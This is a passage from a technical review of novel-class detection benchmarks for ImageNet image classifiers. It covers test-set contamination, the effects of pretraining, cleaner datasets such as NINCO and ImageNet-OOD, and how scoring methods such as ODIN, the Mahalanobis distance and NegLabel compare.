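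ODIN helped most classifiers and harmed some, and which ones it helped depended on the level. Galil and colleagues write that it barely improved ViT-L/32-384 at level 0, where AUROC rose by 0.4%, but improved it significantly at level 10, where AUROC rose by 9%. However, AUROC at level 0 was already 0.992, so it could not rise much further. The share of pairs in which the novel image wrongly gets the higher score fell proportionally more at level 0, by almost half (from 0.85% to 0.45%), than at level 10, where it fell by a fifth (from 30% to about 24%). The change at level 0 could be worthwhile for a system that mostly meets easy novel classes.

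Entropy gave smaller but more dependable gains. The median classifier improved at every level except 7, 8 and 9. Monte Carlo dropout also helped, particularly at the lower levels, and was usually slightly better than entropy alone. For ViT-L/32-384, however, it did worse than entropy while using 30 times the computation. In the preprint, Galil and colleagues had called it the most potent function they tried, but had compared it only with entropy and the softmax response, on two older families of convolutional networks, MobileNets and VGGs.

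Monte Carlo dropout has another drawback on known classes. In the companion study, Galil and colleagues found that it lowered ID ranking in all eleven networks they tested, for instance from 0.863 to 0.843 in a VGG-11. It may therefore help a system detect unknown objects but make it worse at catching ordinary mistakes, if the system uses a single score for both.

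## Later checks of the test images and of the findings, 2023 to 2026

### Known objects in the novel images

The framework assumes that any label a classifier gives an image from a novel class is wrong. In June 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by looking through 400 random images from each of the main tests for ImageNet classifiers. They found objects from known classes in 38.2% of the framework's images, compared with 20.2% for ImageNet-O. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five percentage points either way. Some other tests had higher rates, including 59.5% for the Places scenes that Huang and Li had picked to show concepts missing from ImageNet-1k. The rate for their iNaturalist plants was only 2.5%.

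Some of this contamination comes from the classes themselves. The framework counts "orange tree" as novel, although "orange" is a known class. WordNet doesn't link "police dog" to any breed, although most pictures in that class show German shepherds. Other images contain a known object by accident. A picture of a table knife may include a plate, which is a known class, and a filter based on class names couldn't detect it.

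In these cases, a classifier that confidently gives a correct label is counted as making a mistake. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that this counted as a successful detection.

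Known or doubtful objects in the test images distort comparisons between classifiers. On the framework's 400 images, ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had an FPR at 95% TPR of 46.5% with the softmax response. Without the images that showed such objects, its FPR was 36.8%. The FPR of a ResNet-50 only fell from 66.5% to 65.1%, so the gap between the networks widened from 20 points to 28. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), reports that the cleaned sample has 212 images. These figures imply that ConvNeXt-B accepted about 57% of the 188 removed images, against 37% of the clean ones. The ResNet-50 accepted about 68% and 65%, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

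A simple calculation shows how much contamination could matter for AUROC. Suppose a share c of the supposedly novel images contains known objects. A detector separates the truly novel images from known ones perfectly, but scores the contaminated images like any other known images. A random known image then beats a truly novel one every time and a contaminated one half the time, so

AUROC = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2.

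With c = 0.382, the result is 0.81. A detector can exceed this value because an object in the background often gets a lower score than one in an ordinary photograph of its class. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 10,350 of the framework's images as one fixed test, and their best detector for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, reached 0.966. If those images are contaminated to a similar degree, most of the contaminated ones must have scored lower than typical known images.

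The same formula limits the share of images in a severity level that a classifier scores like known ones. If the AUROC is A, that share can't exceed 2(1 − A). For ViT-L/32-384 with the softmax response, the limit is 1.6% at level 0, 14% at level 5 and 60% at level 10. The easy levels therefore can't contain many known objects that this classifier recognises confidently, but the hardest level could.

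Contamination is likely to be concentrated at the highest severity levels, though this is an inference, since the 38.2% figure isn't broken down by level. The procedure sorts classes by average confidence, and a class whose pictures mostly show a known object should get a high average from any classifier that recognises the object. Known objects that appear by accident should matter less, because they are in only some of the 150 images used for each severity score. Some of a classifier's "hardest novel classes" may therefore be classes that it labels correctly. This could partly explain why a typical AUROC at level 10 was close to chance, and why accuracy predicted detection less well at levels 9 and 10. The level 10 results most need repeating with clean images.

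### Pretraining on the novel classes

Many of the 525 classifiers were pretrained on the labeled classes of ImageNet-21k before their final training on ImageNet-1k, so they had already seen the "novel" classes with their correct labels. A network trained to distinguish viceroy butterflies from monarchs may still represent the difference, which would give it an advantage over a network that was never shown a viceroy. One of the successful vision transformer recipes did not use this pretraining, but earlier exposure to the "novel" classes could still explain some of the benefit that Galil and colleagues attributed to pretraining.

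Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an effect with NINCO, their test of 64 novel classes, 55 of which overlap with ImageNet-21k. If pretraining helped because it exposed models to the test classes, it should help mainly with those 55. They noticed no substantial difference between the 55 and the other nine, but warned that the classes also differ in difficulty.

Their detailed results do contain some sign of an effect, however. They tested seven architectures with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. With the softmax response, pretraining lowered the average FPR by about 14 points on the 55 overlapping classes and by about 7 points on the other nine. The benefit was larger on the overlapping classes for all seven architectures, although for one the difference was only half a point. Nine classes are too few to settle the matter, but most likely pretraining helps in general and helps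 more with classes it covered. Every novel class in the framework comes from ImageNet-21k, so the framework's results probably overstate how much pretraining would help with objects from outside that collection.

### Cleaner tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test requires looking at every image. They did so for NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images. More than half of its classes are species from iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify pictures of wildlife. They displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each picture to help them remember the 1,000 known classes. They removed any picture that showed even part of an object from a known class, and any they weren't sure about.

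NINCO keeps close lookalikes of known classes as long as they belong to a different class. One of the hardest is the Galápagos fur seal. The best detector in the study accepted 98% of the fur seal pictures as showing a known class, and classifiers often confused the animal with one such class, the sea lion. But a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the same pictures as fur seals, so the difference is visible in the pictures, as it is with the viceroy.

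Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, were more worried that a detector might react to where a picture came from instead of what it shows. They took all their novel images from ImageNet-21k, so that the known and novel images came from the same collection process. They then removed every class of organism, because WordNet mixes scientific and everyday categories and doesn't, for example, place "cattle" under "herbivore". They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six removing mislabelled pictures, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

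They also criticise the framework for including "basin" as a novel class. ImageNet-1k has a "lakeside" class, and many pictures from the two look the same. Unlike the viceroy, which an expert can recognise, a picture that could equally well belong to a known class gives a detector no basis for marking it as novel. ImageNet-OOD avoids such cases, but by removing all organisms it also loses the viceroy and many other fair but difficult tests.

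Both new tests use the same images for every classifier, as does OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests that groups datasets by how much their content differs from the known classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) still used OpenOOD's groups, with NINCO and the Hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark as "near" and plants, textures and general photographs as "far". Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the Hard set images they inspected.

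Difficulty can vary a lot between classifiers, which fixed groups like these don't show. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best FPR among 21 detectors for several networks and datasets. For a ResNet-50, textures were much easier than the framework's images (33.7% against 56.8%), but for EVA02-L they were harder (21.2% against 13.8%). Contamination explains part of this, since the two tests are about equally hard for EVA02-L after cleaning (9.7% and 9.0%). But the large gap for the ResNet-50 suggests that difficulty depends on the network, as El-Yaniv and his coauthors argued.

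Even so, neither of these 2026 studies used the tailored levels. Krumpl and colleagues discuss the framework paper's finding about accuracy but test on fixed datasets, and Rozumnyi and colleagues treat the framework's images as another fixed dataset. Fixed datasets are more practical because the full procedure would need a separate set of levels for each combination of network and detector, and eight networks and 21 detectors make 168 combinations.

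### Accuracy, architecture and newer detectors

Krumpl and colleagues questioned the framework paper's finding that more accurate classifiers are better at detection. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k with different methods, testing each with 21 detectors on eight datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Most networks in this range were trained adversarially, which lowers accuracy. Beyond that point, the correlation was −0.082, so more accurate networks were very slightly worse at detection.

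This doesn't contradict the positive correlation that Galil and colleagues found, because they compared many architectures. Suppose two training recipes give a small architecture accuracies of 76% and 79% and AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.79. The same recipes give a larger architecture accuracies of 84% and 87% and AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89. For both architectures, the recipe that gives higher accuracy produces the worse detector, yet the rank correlation across all four networks is 0.6. Accuracy can therefore help in choosing an architecture even if it is a poor guide to choosing a training recipe.

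Part of the original correlation may also come from how the softmax response works as a score. It tends to be low for known images that a classifier mislabels, so these are hard to separate from novel ones. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 0.907 for correctly labelled known images and 0.677 for mislabelled ones. With those values, raising accuracy from 76% to 86% would add 0.023 to the overall AUROC without any change in how the network responds to novel objects. This effect can't explain the whole correlation, because detection first improved and then worsened as accuracy increased in both groups of known images.

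Krumpl and his coauthors attribute the decline to aggressive training methods such as CutMix and MixUp, which blend training images and their labels. These methods narrowed the range of the networks' top logits, so the logits for known and novel images overlapped more. The evidence comes from a different architecture, but it strengthens the case that CutMix hurt the weaker vision transformers in the framework's study.

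They also found that the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Max-logit's uneven results in the 2023 study are an example of this effect.

The strength of vision transformers also seems to depend on the detector. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that with the softmax response, their best vision transformer had a higher average FPR (51.9%) than ConvNeXt-B (47.2%). With the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each known class, the transformer's FPR fell to 27.5%, the best result in the study, while ConvNeXt-B's rose slightly. The advantage of such transformers may therefore lie mainly in their internal features.

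CLIP did much worse on NINCO than in the framework. With the cosine score that Galil and colleagues used, the larger of two CLIP models had an FPR of 72.5%, about the same as a ResNet-50 with the softmax response. Applying a softmax to the similarities lowered this to 67.1%. NINCO has many close lookalikes, so it probably resembles the framework's hardest level more than the easy levels where CLIP excelled.

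Yang and colleagues tested nine detection methods on 13 architectures and found that the newer ones improved very little on the softmax response at detecting the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. The newer methods responded more strongly to unfamiliar-looking pictures of known classes. For example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the predicted label, but sharply lowered the confidence rank that two newer detectors gave it. This sensitivity may be why the Mahalanobis distance looked so good on NINCO, whose pictures mostly come from outside ImageNet.

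The Mahalanobis distance can also fail on very simple images. In a set of artificial tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, it accepted every plain black, white or grey image when used with a ConvNeXt that had no ImageNet-21k pretraining. The softmax response rejected them all.

### Novel objects among the known images

The framework takes its known images from the ImageNet-1k validation set, which has the opposite problem, because some of its images show none of the 1,000 known classes. A recent project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, with help from an AI model's description and a reverse image search, and brought in a third when the two disagreed. The annotators found a known class in 962 images and couldn't decide on 980. In the remaining 655, which make up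 Fi-ImageNet-1k, they could identify what was shown, and it belonged to one of 522 classes outside the original 1,000. One of these images shows a Denison barb, a tropical fish, that was originally labelled an electric ray.

These images are only 1.3% of the validation set, so they could have changed the framework's AUROCs by no more than about 0.007. But they are an exceptionally difficult test of novel-class detection. The best FPR for EVA02-L was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The people who built ImageNet had already mistaken these objects for known classes. The training images probably contain similar mistakes, so the classifiers may have learned some of these wrong labels. ImageNet-O was difficult partly because of the quirks of one network, but that isn't the case here.

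Among classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the lowest FPR was 64.4%. DINOv3-7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter network trained on unlabelled images, achieved this using a final layer trained on ImageNet-1k and a refined version of the Mahalanobis distance. With 655 images, the standard error is almost two points, so this is no real improvement on EVA02-L.

Rozumnyi and colleagues got better results from models that, like CLIP, compare images with text. They used a method called NegLabel, which adds a list of names for things outside the known classes. The confidence score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the known names:

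s(x) = K / (K + N),

where K is the sum of exp(cos(v(x), t)/0.01) over the known names t, and N is the same sum over the added names. Suppose a picture of a viceroy has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "monarch butterfly" and 0.32 to "viceroy butterfly", and all other similarities are negligible. Without the second name, the score would be 1. With it, the score is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The results for SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest of these models, show how much depends on the added names:

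| Names added to the 1,000 known classes | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet terms chosen to be unlike the known classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 lookalikes suggested by GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the 522 novel classes | 6.0% |

Using the WordNet terms and the lookalikes together gave an FPR of 51.2%, the lowest of any method that doesn't require knowing the novel classes in advance. The 6.0% FPR isn't achievable in practice, but it shows that the model can tell most of these objects apart from the known classes when given the right names.

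The best list also depends on how close the novel objects are to the known ones. Averaged over eight image-text models, the lookalikes had a lower FPR than the WordNet terms on Fi-ImageNet-1k (58.6% against 74.6%). On the 10,350 images from the framework, most of which are easier, the WordNet terms had the lower FPR (36.0% against 50.0%). Researchers who used only one of these tests would have chosen the worse list for the other, which is a good reason to test at several levels of difficulty.
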